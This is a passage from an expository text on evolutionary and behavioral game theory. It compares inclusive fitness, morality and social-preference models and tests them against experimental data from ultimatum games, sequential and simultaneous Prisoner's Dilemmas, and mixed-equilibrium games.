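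Hamilton proposed inclusive fitness for cases like the donation game, where the effects of the two players' actions add up. In that game, both formulas give the same threshold, c/b. But Bergstrom recounts that the biologist Alan Grafen used a version of Chicken to show that the formulas can give different results when the effects aren't additive.

In the Chicken game with payoffs (4, 3, 0, 1), suppose relatedness is 0.4 and everybody swerves, earning 3. If one driver goes straight instead, that driver gains 1 and the relative loses 2. The linear formula gives 1 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.2, which is positive, so going straight should spread. But a driver with a rare gene for going straight meets another carrier 40% of the time, and they crash and earn 0. The average payoff is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, less than the 3 from swerving, so the gene dies out. As in Game A, the linear formula leaves out the chance that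 both relatives carry the same gene.

If genes can instead program a mixture, a driver who goes straight one time in eight averages 3.01 and can invade. The population then settles at the linear model's mixed equilibrium, in which drivers swerve about 93% of the time. Grafen remarked that in this case inclusive fitness "amazingly happens to give the correct answer". It does so because, when everyone uses the same strategy, both formulas give the same value for a very small change in one's own mixture and differ only for larger changes.

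So when mixtures are possible, every symmetric equilibrium under personal fitness is also one under inclusive fitness, but the converse is false. Bergstrom reverses this relationship. Game B is a counterexample to that reversed version, because at r = 0.3 mutual cooperation is an equilibrium under inclusive fitness but not under personal fitness.

Alger and Weibull extend the argument from genes for actions to preferences, and from relatives to anyone who tends to meet similar people. Their *index of assortativity* measures how much more likely people with a rare new preference are to meet each other than other people are to meet them. They show that evolution favours a degree of morality equal to this index when preferences are hidden. People with this degree of morality already behave in the way that would give a rare newcomer the highest payoff, so newcomers can't do better.

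The index is 1/2 for full siblings and 0 when people meet entirely at random, in which case selection favours selfishness, as Possajennikov also found. If a new teacher changes the business ethics of 40 students in a class of 100, and half of all graduates form partnerships with classmates, the index is about 0.2. The same person may therefore be quite moral within the family and nearly selfish in the market, even towards people whose payoffs matter to them equally. Selfish people don't always die out, however. In Game A, moral players with κ below 1/4 defect just as selfish ones do, so selection favours neither.

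### Predictions that could tell the models apart

The table gives the pure equilibria of four games when both players have the same preferences. CC means both cooperate, DD means both defect, and CD means one cooperates and the other defects. The last row assumes that moral players can't randomise.

| Model | Game A (5, 3, 1, 0) | Game B (5, 4, 2, 0) | Chicken (4, 3, 0, 1) | Stag Hunt (3, 4, 2, 0) |
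|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight λ from −1 to 1 | DD; above 1/4, CD; above 2/3, CC | DD; above 1/4, CC and DD; above 2/3, CC | DD; above −1/4, CD; above 1/2, CC | DD; above −1/4, CC and DD |
| Fehr and Schmidt, envy α and guilt β | DD; also CC if β is above 0.4 | DD; also CC if β is above 0.2 | CD if α is below 1/3; otherwise DD, and also CC if β is above 1/3 | CC and DD |
| Charness and Rabin, ρ and σ, without reciprocity | CC if ρ is above 0.4; DD if σ is below 0.2; CD if neither | CC if ρ is above 0.2; DD if σ is below 0.4; CD if neither | CC if ρ is above 1/3; DD if σ is below −1/3; CD if neither | CC if ρ is above −1/3; DD if σ is below 2/3; CD if neither |
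| Rabin, stakes X | DD; also CC if X is below 1/4 | DD; also CC if X is below 1/2 | below 1/2, CC and DD; from 1/2 to 1, DD and CD; above 1, CD | CC and DD |
| Alger and Weibull, morality κ | DD; above 1/3, CD; above 1/2, CC | DD; above 1/3, CC and DD; above 1/2, CC | CD; above 1/4, CC | CC and DD; above 1/2, CC |

Mutual cooperation in Game A fits every row, so we can learn little about people's motives from observing it. We learn more from what they do when they expect the other player to defect. Moderate linear altruists and moral players may still cooperate, but inequity-averse players and players in Rabin's model won't.

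An experimenter could also change the payoffs in ways that should affect behaviour under only some of the models. Giving one player a fixed bonus should change behaviour if people compare total payoffs, as in Fehr and Schmidt's model, but not if they put a fixed weight on the other player's payoff, as in the linear model. Multiplying every payoff by ten should reduce cooperation only among Rabin's players. They should also respond differently to a player who is forced to cooperate than to one who chooses to, whereas linear and inequity-averse players should respond to both in the same way.

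Changing the payoffs in Game B can separate altruists from moral players. Lowering the sucker's payoff, S, from 0 to −1 makes defecting on a cooperator more harmful, so the weight an altruist needs to cooperate with a cooperator falls from 1/4 to 1/5. The moral threshold stays at 1/3, because a moral player considers what would happen if both players defected, not the harm to a lone cooperator. Raising P, the payoff when both defect, from 2 to 2.5 raises the moral threshold to 0.4 and leaves the altruist's unchanged.

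The coordination game that pays 2 or 1 is an even simpler test. If a player is sure that the other will choose the worse action but still chooses the better one, both get nothing. Neither altruism nor dislike of inequality can explain that choice. Rabin's model can, but only if the stakes are low and the players expect hostility from each other. A moral player with κ above 1/2 would always choose the better action.

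## Do people in experiments play as the linear model predicts?

To test the linear model, we need to know people's weights. Researchers have estimated them from bargaining and from choices in which the other person has no say. If the model is right, the same weights should also explain how people play other games.

### Weights inferred from bargaining

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, gives each player a private coefficient a between −1 and 1. The player then puts a weight of

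(a + kb)/(1 + k)

on the other player's payoff, where b is the other player's coefficient, or the player's best guess at it. If k is zero, this is the linear model with hidden weights. If k is positive, players care more about people who seem kind and less about people who seem spiteful.

The main data come from ultimatum games over $10 in four countries. Levine used only the last of ten rounds, when players had had time to learn, and sorted the proposers' demands into three groups.

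| Proposer's demand | Share of proposers | Share of these demands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| about $5 | 28% | 100% |
| about $6 | 52% | 82% |
| about $7 or more | 20% | 65% |

Levine assumes three types of player, each making one of these demands, and shows that fixed weights can't explain the table. For 65% of players to accept a demand of $7, the middle type must be indifferent between accepting, which gives them $3 and the proposer $7, and rejecting, which gives both nothing, so their weight must be −3/7. But a proposer with this weight would rather demand $7, which is worth 3.71 to them on average, than $6, which is worth 3.43. So people rejected offers as if they were much more spiteful than their demands implied. A positive k removes the conflict, because a demand of $7 suggests that the proposer is spiteful, and even a fairly tolerant responder may then reject it.

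Levine chooses k = 0.45, near the middle of the range that fits. With this value, 20% of players have a coefficient of −0.9, 52% have −0.22 and 28% have 0.29. The 0.29 comes from a different experiment, in which two players take turns to grab a growing pot of money or pass. On the last turn, a player can keep $3.20 and leave the other $0.80, or pass, which means keeping $1.60 and giving the other $6.40. Passing lowers the player's own payoff by $1.60 and raises the other's by $5.60, so a player must put a weight of at least 2/7 on the other's payoff to pass. Of the players who reached the last turn, 18% passed.

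Levine then used the same estimates to predict the earlier turns of that game. On average, players' choices were worth 1.5 cents per game less than the best choices for people with those coefficients. The gap was 14.5 cents when Levine assumed everyone was selfish. The model also fits an auction in which nine buyers bid for one object. The price rose almost to the object's full value, as it would with selfish buyers. A buyer who bids low doesn't stop the sale, so altruism and spite don't change the best bid.

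The model did less well in a public-goods game. Total contributions were roughly what they would be if 28% of players were altruists, but most contributors gave only some of their tokens. A fixed weight can't explain this, just as it can't explain Zoë's gift to a flatmate. The model also fails in the *dictator game*, where one player decides how to divide a sum of money. It predicts no gifts because every weight is below 1, yet people do give.

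### Weights measured without an opponent

Levine's estimates also imply a lot of spite towards strangers. The average coefficient is −0.21, and the three types put weights of −0.69, −0.22 and 0.13 on the payoff of a stranger with that coefficient. Nearly three quarters of people would therefore give up some money to hurt a stranger. Cooperating in Games A and B takes a weight of at least 1/4, so nobody would do so.

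Psychologists who measure social value orientation get very different results. They ask people to divide money between themselves and someone who has no choice to make, so the answers don't depend on what people expect the other person to do. In the *slider measure*, which Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf published in 2011, each of six main questions offers nine divisions along a line. One line runs from 100 for oneself and 50 for the other person to 85 each. Choosing 85 each over the 100/50 division means giving up 15 so that the other person gets 35 more, which a linear player does if their weight is above 3/7.

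To score the answers, researchers average the amounts that the chooser and the other person received over the six questions, then subtract 50 from each average. The results are the coordinates of a point on the plane described earlier, and the tangent of its angle is the weight λ. But a linear player would always choose one end of each line, except in ties. For someone who picks points in the middle, the score is a useful summary of their generosity, but not a fixed rate at which they trade their own payoff for the other's.

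In typical samples of adults, up to 60% are prosocial, 30–40% care mainly about their own payoff, and 5–10% are competitive, meaning they will accept a lower payoff to get further ahead of the other person. Prosocial people may want a high total payoff or an equal split, and the slider measure has nine extra questions to distinguish these motives.

Spite therefore seems to be much rarer than Levine's estimates suggest. Most likely, people who reject a low offer in the ultimatum game are reacting to that offer rather than wishing strangers harm in general. Levine's model partly allows for this by letting the weight depend on the proposer's apparent character, but it still requires a fifth of the population to be extremely spiteful. Levine acknowledges that a four-player experiment by Van Huyck and colleagues found very little spite, though people could easily have been spiteful in it. Charness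 and Rabin's games also suggest that spite is rare.

Measured preferences do predict how people play other games. In *Distributional Preferences Explain Individual Behavior Across Games and Time*, Hedegaard, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2019) measured preferences about who gets what in a large and varied sample of Danes, who also played a trust game and a public-goods game. These preferences were a better predictor of play than any of 21 other characteristics. The experiment was spread over a year, so at least part of these preferences must be fairly stable.

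However, social value orientation only partly predicts cooperation. In a 2009 meta-analysis of 82 estimates, Balliet, Parks and Joireman found an average correlation of 0.30 between the two in social dilemmas, which means that orientation accounts for about 9% of the variation in cooperation. The correlation was 0.39 when participants were unpaid and 0.23 when they were paid. The linear model doesn't predict a perfect correlation, because a player whose weight lies between the two thresholds may cooperate or defect depending on what they expect the other player to do.

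### How cooperation varies with the payoffs

The payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma determine how altruistic a linear altruist must be to cooperate. The threshold is (T − R)/(R − S) against a cooperator and (P − S)/(T − P) against a defector.

*Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) combined 96 experiments with more than 3,500 participants. In one-shot games, cooperation depended most on risk, measured as (P − S)/P. Temptation, measured as (T − R)/T, added nothing. But some of the games weren't strictly Prisoner's Dilemmas. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) re-analysed only the 36 of the 73 one-shot games that met both conditions for one, T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. The estimated effect of risk shrank from −0.26 to −0.05, too small to distinguish from zero.

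Gächter and colleagues then ran their own experiments with eight games. About 280 students and online workers played all eight and learned no results until the end. Another 1,609 online workers played one game each. The next table lists their cooperation rates and adds the linear model's thresholds.

| T, R, P, S | Threshold against a cooperator | Threshold against a defector | Students | Online, all eight games | Online, one game |
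|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600, 500, 200, 90 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 49% | 59% | 61% |
| 600, 500, 200, 20 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 45% | 60% | 64% |
| 800, 500, 200, 90 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 36% | 47% | 59% |
| 800, 500, 200, 20 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 38% | 40% | 53% |
| 600, 500, 400, 180 | 0.31 | 1.10 | 38% | 50% | 47% |
| 600, 500, 400, 40 | 0.22 | 1.80 | 33% | 48% | 50% |
| 800, 500, 400, 180 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 28% | 45% | 56% |
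| 800, 500, 400, 40 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 28% | 42% | 53% |

People cooperated more when mutual cooperation paid much better than mutual defection, the only result that held in every experiment. A higher temptation reduced cooperation among people who played all eight games, but had no clear effect on those who played only one. Risk had no clear effect on anyone.

This is close to what the linear model predicts. Doubling P and S, as in the last four games, raises both thresholds, so cooperation should fall whatever people expect the other player to do. It fell in 10 of the 12 comparisons in the table. Changing T or S alone moves the two thresholds in opposite directions. For example, a lower S reduces what a player gets from cooperating with a defector, but it also makes defecting on a cooperator more harmful. The effect on cooperation depends on people's weights and expectations, and may be close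 to zero.

| Change in one payoff | Threshold against a cooperator | Threshold against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Higher R | falls | no change |
| Higher P | no change | rises |
| Higher T | rises | falls |
| Lower S | falls | rises |

The first two rows also match earlier experiments that Gächter and colleagues review. Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini changed only R and found that cooperation rose with it. Engel and Zhurakhovska changed only P across 11 games and found that cooperation fell as P rose.

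The model also explains the success of an older measure. In 1967, Anatol Rapoport proposed to predict cooperation with the *K-index*,

K = (R − P)/(T − S).

For a player who thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect, the threshold weight given earlier is (T − R + P − S)/(T + R − P − S), which is equal to

(1 − K)/(1 + K).

Ranking games by K is therefore the same as ranking them by how little altruism such a player needs. Among the students, the rank correlation between K and cooperation was 0.90. In the two online groups it was about 0.6, which could be due to chance because there were only eight games.

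But the rates themselves are harder to explain. From the first game in the table to the last, this threshold rises from 0.26 to 0.77, yet cooperation among people who played one game falls only from 61% to 53%. If everyone thought the other player equally likely to cooperate or defect, more than half of the people in the last game would need a weight above 0.77.

The relationship between people's expectations and their choices is also hard to reconcile with the linear model. In the four games with P = 200, T + S is larger than R + P on average, so the model predicts that people who are more confident the other player will cooperate should be slightly less likely to cooperate. In the four games with P = 400, they should be more likely to. But in both sets of games, people who were ten percentage points more confident were about 4 to 7 points more likely to cooperate. This is evidence against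 the linear model, but it isn't decisive, because people may choose an action first and then report a belief that justifies it.

### What people do when they know the other player's choice

We can remove this doubt by letting one player see the other's move before choosing. *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma* (Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues, 2020) uses such a game, with payoffs (T, R, P, S) = (50, 30, 10, 5). The second mover doesn't have to guess what the first mover did, so we can interpret the second mover's choice without assuming an equilibrium.

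As in Game A, the actions are strategic substitutes. Cooperating with a defector lowers the second mover's payoff by 5 and raises the first mover's by 40, so the threshold is 1/8. Cooperating with a cooperator lowers the second mover's payoff by 20 and raises the first mover's by 25, so the threshold is 4/5. A linear altruist with a weight between 1/8 and 4/5 should cooperate with a defector and defect against a cooperator.

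Ninety-six students in Zurich played for money. Each chose an action as first mover and a reply to each possible first move, before a die decided which role would count.

| Second mover's replies | People | Weight that would explain them |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 45 | below 1/8 |
| Cooperate only with a defector | 6 | 1/8 to 4/5 |
| Always cooperate | 9 | above 4/5 |
| Cooperate only with a cooperator | 36 | none |

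Among second movers, 47% cooperated with a cooperator and 16% with a defector. If each person put a fixed weight on the other player's payoff, the second figure could not be lower than the first, because anyone altruistic enough to cooperate with a cooperator in this game would also cooperate with a defector. Of the 51 people who ever cooperated as second movers, 36 did so only with a cooperator, which no fixed weight can explain. Only six cooperated just with a defector, as moderate altruists would, and that is few enough that some may have made mistakes.

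In Levine's version of the model, the weight a player puts on another's payoff rises when that person seems kind. This still doesn't explain why people cooperate with cooperators, because the highest weight among Levine's estimated types is 0.29, far below the 4/5 needed.

Miettinen and colleagues also compared six models. They sorted people into eight groups by their three choices and fitted each model separately to each group, using people's stated beliefs to judge their choices as first movers. A vague model can fit many choices by luck, so they calculated a score that subtracts the share of possible observations the model would fit. For this score they used only four groups, one for each row of the table above.

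| Model | Share of people explained, eight groups | Score, four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Selfishness | 28% | 0.16 |
| Linear altruism | 44% | 0.02 |
| Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion | 60% | 0.28 |
| Charness and Rabin, without reciprocity | 82% | 0.26 |
| Charness and Rabin, with reciprocity | 83% | 0.26 |
| Alger and Weibull's moral players | 83% | 0.33 |

Linear altruism explains the behaviour of more people than selfishness does, but it scores worse because it allows many more patterns of behaviour. The ranking of the other models changes with the method, so none is clearly best. Inequity aversion can't explain the 15 people who cooperated with a defector.

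Charness and Rabin's model differs only slightly from the linear one. It explains the 36 conditional cooperators if they care about the other player when they are ahead (ρ above 4/9) and hardly at all when they are behind (σ below 1/9). In the linear model's terms, these weights are above 4/5 and below 1/8.

This experiment used only one set of payoffs. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022) had people play eight sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas and found that most second movers changed their strategy from game to game. Conditional cooperation was more common when defecting on a cooperator gained the second mover less and when it harmed the first mover more. This gain and harm are the numerator and denominator of the threshold (T − R)/(R − S), so people who face a cooperator do seem to weigh their own loss against the other's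 gain, much as linear altruists would. However, it is a mistake to assume that they give the same weight to a defector's payoff.

### Games with only a mixed equilibrium

Other experiments test the linear model's claims about mixed equilibria. Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura had 864 people play 12 two-by-two games that have no pure equilibrium. Each person played one game for 200 rounds, always in the same role, against randomly changing opponents. Tavoni (2008), in *The role of fairness motives and spatial considerations*, re-analysed six of these games, including this one:

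| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 10, 12 | 4, 22 |
| **Down** | 9, 9 | 14, 8 |

In the selfish equilibrium, player 1 chooses Up 9% of the time and player 2 chooses Left 91% of the time. In the experiment, the rates were 14% and 56%.

We can calculate the weights that would produce these rates. The rate of Left depends on player 1's weight λ. Choosing Up instead of Down is worth 1 + 3λ to player 1 against Left and −10 + 14λ against Right, so player 2 must choose Left with probability

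(10 − 14λ)/(11 − 11λ).

This is 56% if λ is 0.49. By the same method, the rate of Up implies a weight of −0.16 for player 2. Player 1 would have to be quite altruistic and player 2 mildly spiteful, but nothing about the roles suggests that kinder people ended up in one of them.

Across the six games, the implied weight for player 1 is always positive, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 and averaging 0.32. The implied weight for player 2 ranges from −0.33 to 0.22 and averages close to zero.

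Giving everyone the same weight doesn't improve the predictions much. Tavoni measures error on a scale where 1 corresponds to a typical miss of ten percentage points. The selfish equilibrium has an average error of 1.48, and the best shared weight, just under 0.2, reduces it only to about 1.0. A higher weight would make Right dominant for player 2 in the game above, but people in that role chose Left more than half the time.

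*Impulse balance equilibrium*, a rival concept that Selten and Chmura tested, does much better without assuming any altruism, with an average error of 0.22. It assumes that after each round, players feel an impulse towards the action they didn't take if it would have paid more, in proportion to the amount they missed. Losses below a payoff they could have guaranteed themselves count double. In equilibrium, each player's impulses towards the two actions balance.

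Tavoni then replaced the double-counting of losses with Fehr and Schmidt's envy and guilt. Using the same levels of envy and guilt in all six games gave an error of 0.28, slightly worse than before. Without the game shown above, the error was 0.08, compared with 0.20 for the original version. So including envy and guilt may improve the predictions in five of the games, but learning from missed payoffs explains most of the departure from Nash equilibrium.

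The other six of Selten and Chmura's games would be a good control. Each has the same selfish equilibrium as one of the games above, but the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so no weight below 1 changes that equilibrium. Any departure from it must have another cause. If players depart just as far from it in the paired game, altruism would explain little of their behavior there. Tavoni uses only the six games in which the total varies.

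The implied weights can be strange. In the inspection experiment of Nosenzo and colleagues, workers shirked much less than selfish players would. In the mixed equilibrium, workers work more often for a spiteful employer, so the linear model would explain the low shirking by giving employers spiteful weights. It seems more likely that many workers felt they ought to work.

Levine suggests that altruism and spite might explain departures from mixed equilibria. He also writes that spite should raise players' equilibrium payoffs in symmetric games. This is true of the mixed equilibrium in the Stag Hunt but not of the one in Chicken.

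### Beliefs, noise and the choice of equilibrium

When players choose at the same time, or move first, their choices also depend on what they expect the other player to do. In the Zurich experiment, a selfish first mover who knew exactly how often second movers cooperated would earn about 16.7 on average by cooperating and about 16.3 by defecting. The 56% of people who cooperated as first movers could therefore have done so without caring about anyone else.

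Participants' expectations differed widely. Conditional cooperators thought that 67% of second movers would reward cooperation, people who always defected thought 35% would, and 47% actually did. Miettinen and colleagues found that people tend to expect others to act as they would themselves, and to be too hopeful about outcomes that would benefit them. An analyst who assumes that everyone's beliefs are correct will mistake some of this optimism for altruism.

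Beliefs also matter in repeated games. Hashidate cites a 2024 study by Gill and Rosokha in which people's beliefs about a partner strongly predicted whether they cooperated, and those beliefs became more accurate with experience.

People also make mistakes, or choose almost at random. In the eight games of Gächter and colleagues, 30% of the students and 36% of the online workers at least once cooperated in a game where mutual cooperation gained little but defected in the matching game where it gained more. No linear player with steady beliefs would do this. Most people who played only one game expected the other player to choose the action labelled "A", though the experimenters assigned the labels at random. Random choice would produce a cooperation rate of 50% in every game, so it may be one reason that group's rates vary so little between games.

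Economists often allow for mistakes by assuming that people choose the better action more often the larger its advantage. The estimated weight on the other player's payoff then depends on whether the model assumes that everyone has the same weight. When Miettinen and colleagues fitted a single weight to all 96 people, the best estimate was zero, largely because about 85% of them defected when the other player defected. Baader and colleagues estimated each person's weight and tendency to make mistakes separately, and found that most people had a clearly positive weight.

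Finally, the weight we infer from simultaneous play depends on which equilibrium we assume. Suppose 20% of people cooperate in Game B in one town and 80% do in another. If everyone in a town has the same weight and plays the mixed equilibrium, the weights are 0.56 in the first town and 0.32 in the second, so the less cooperative town is more altruistic. If weights vary and are hidden, 0.56 and 0.32 are instead the cutoffs above which people cooperate. Then 20% of people in the first town have weights above 0.56 and 80% of people in the second have weights above 0.32, so the second town may well be more altruistic. The two towns could even have the same distribution of weights and differ only in what people expect each other to do.
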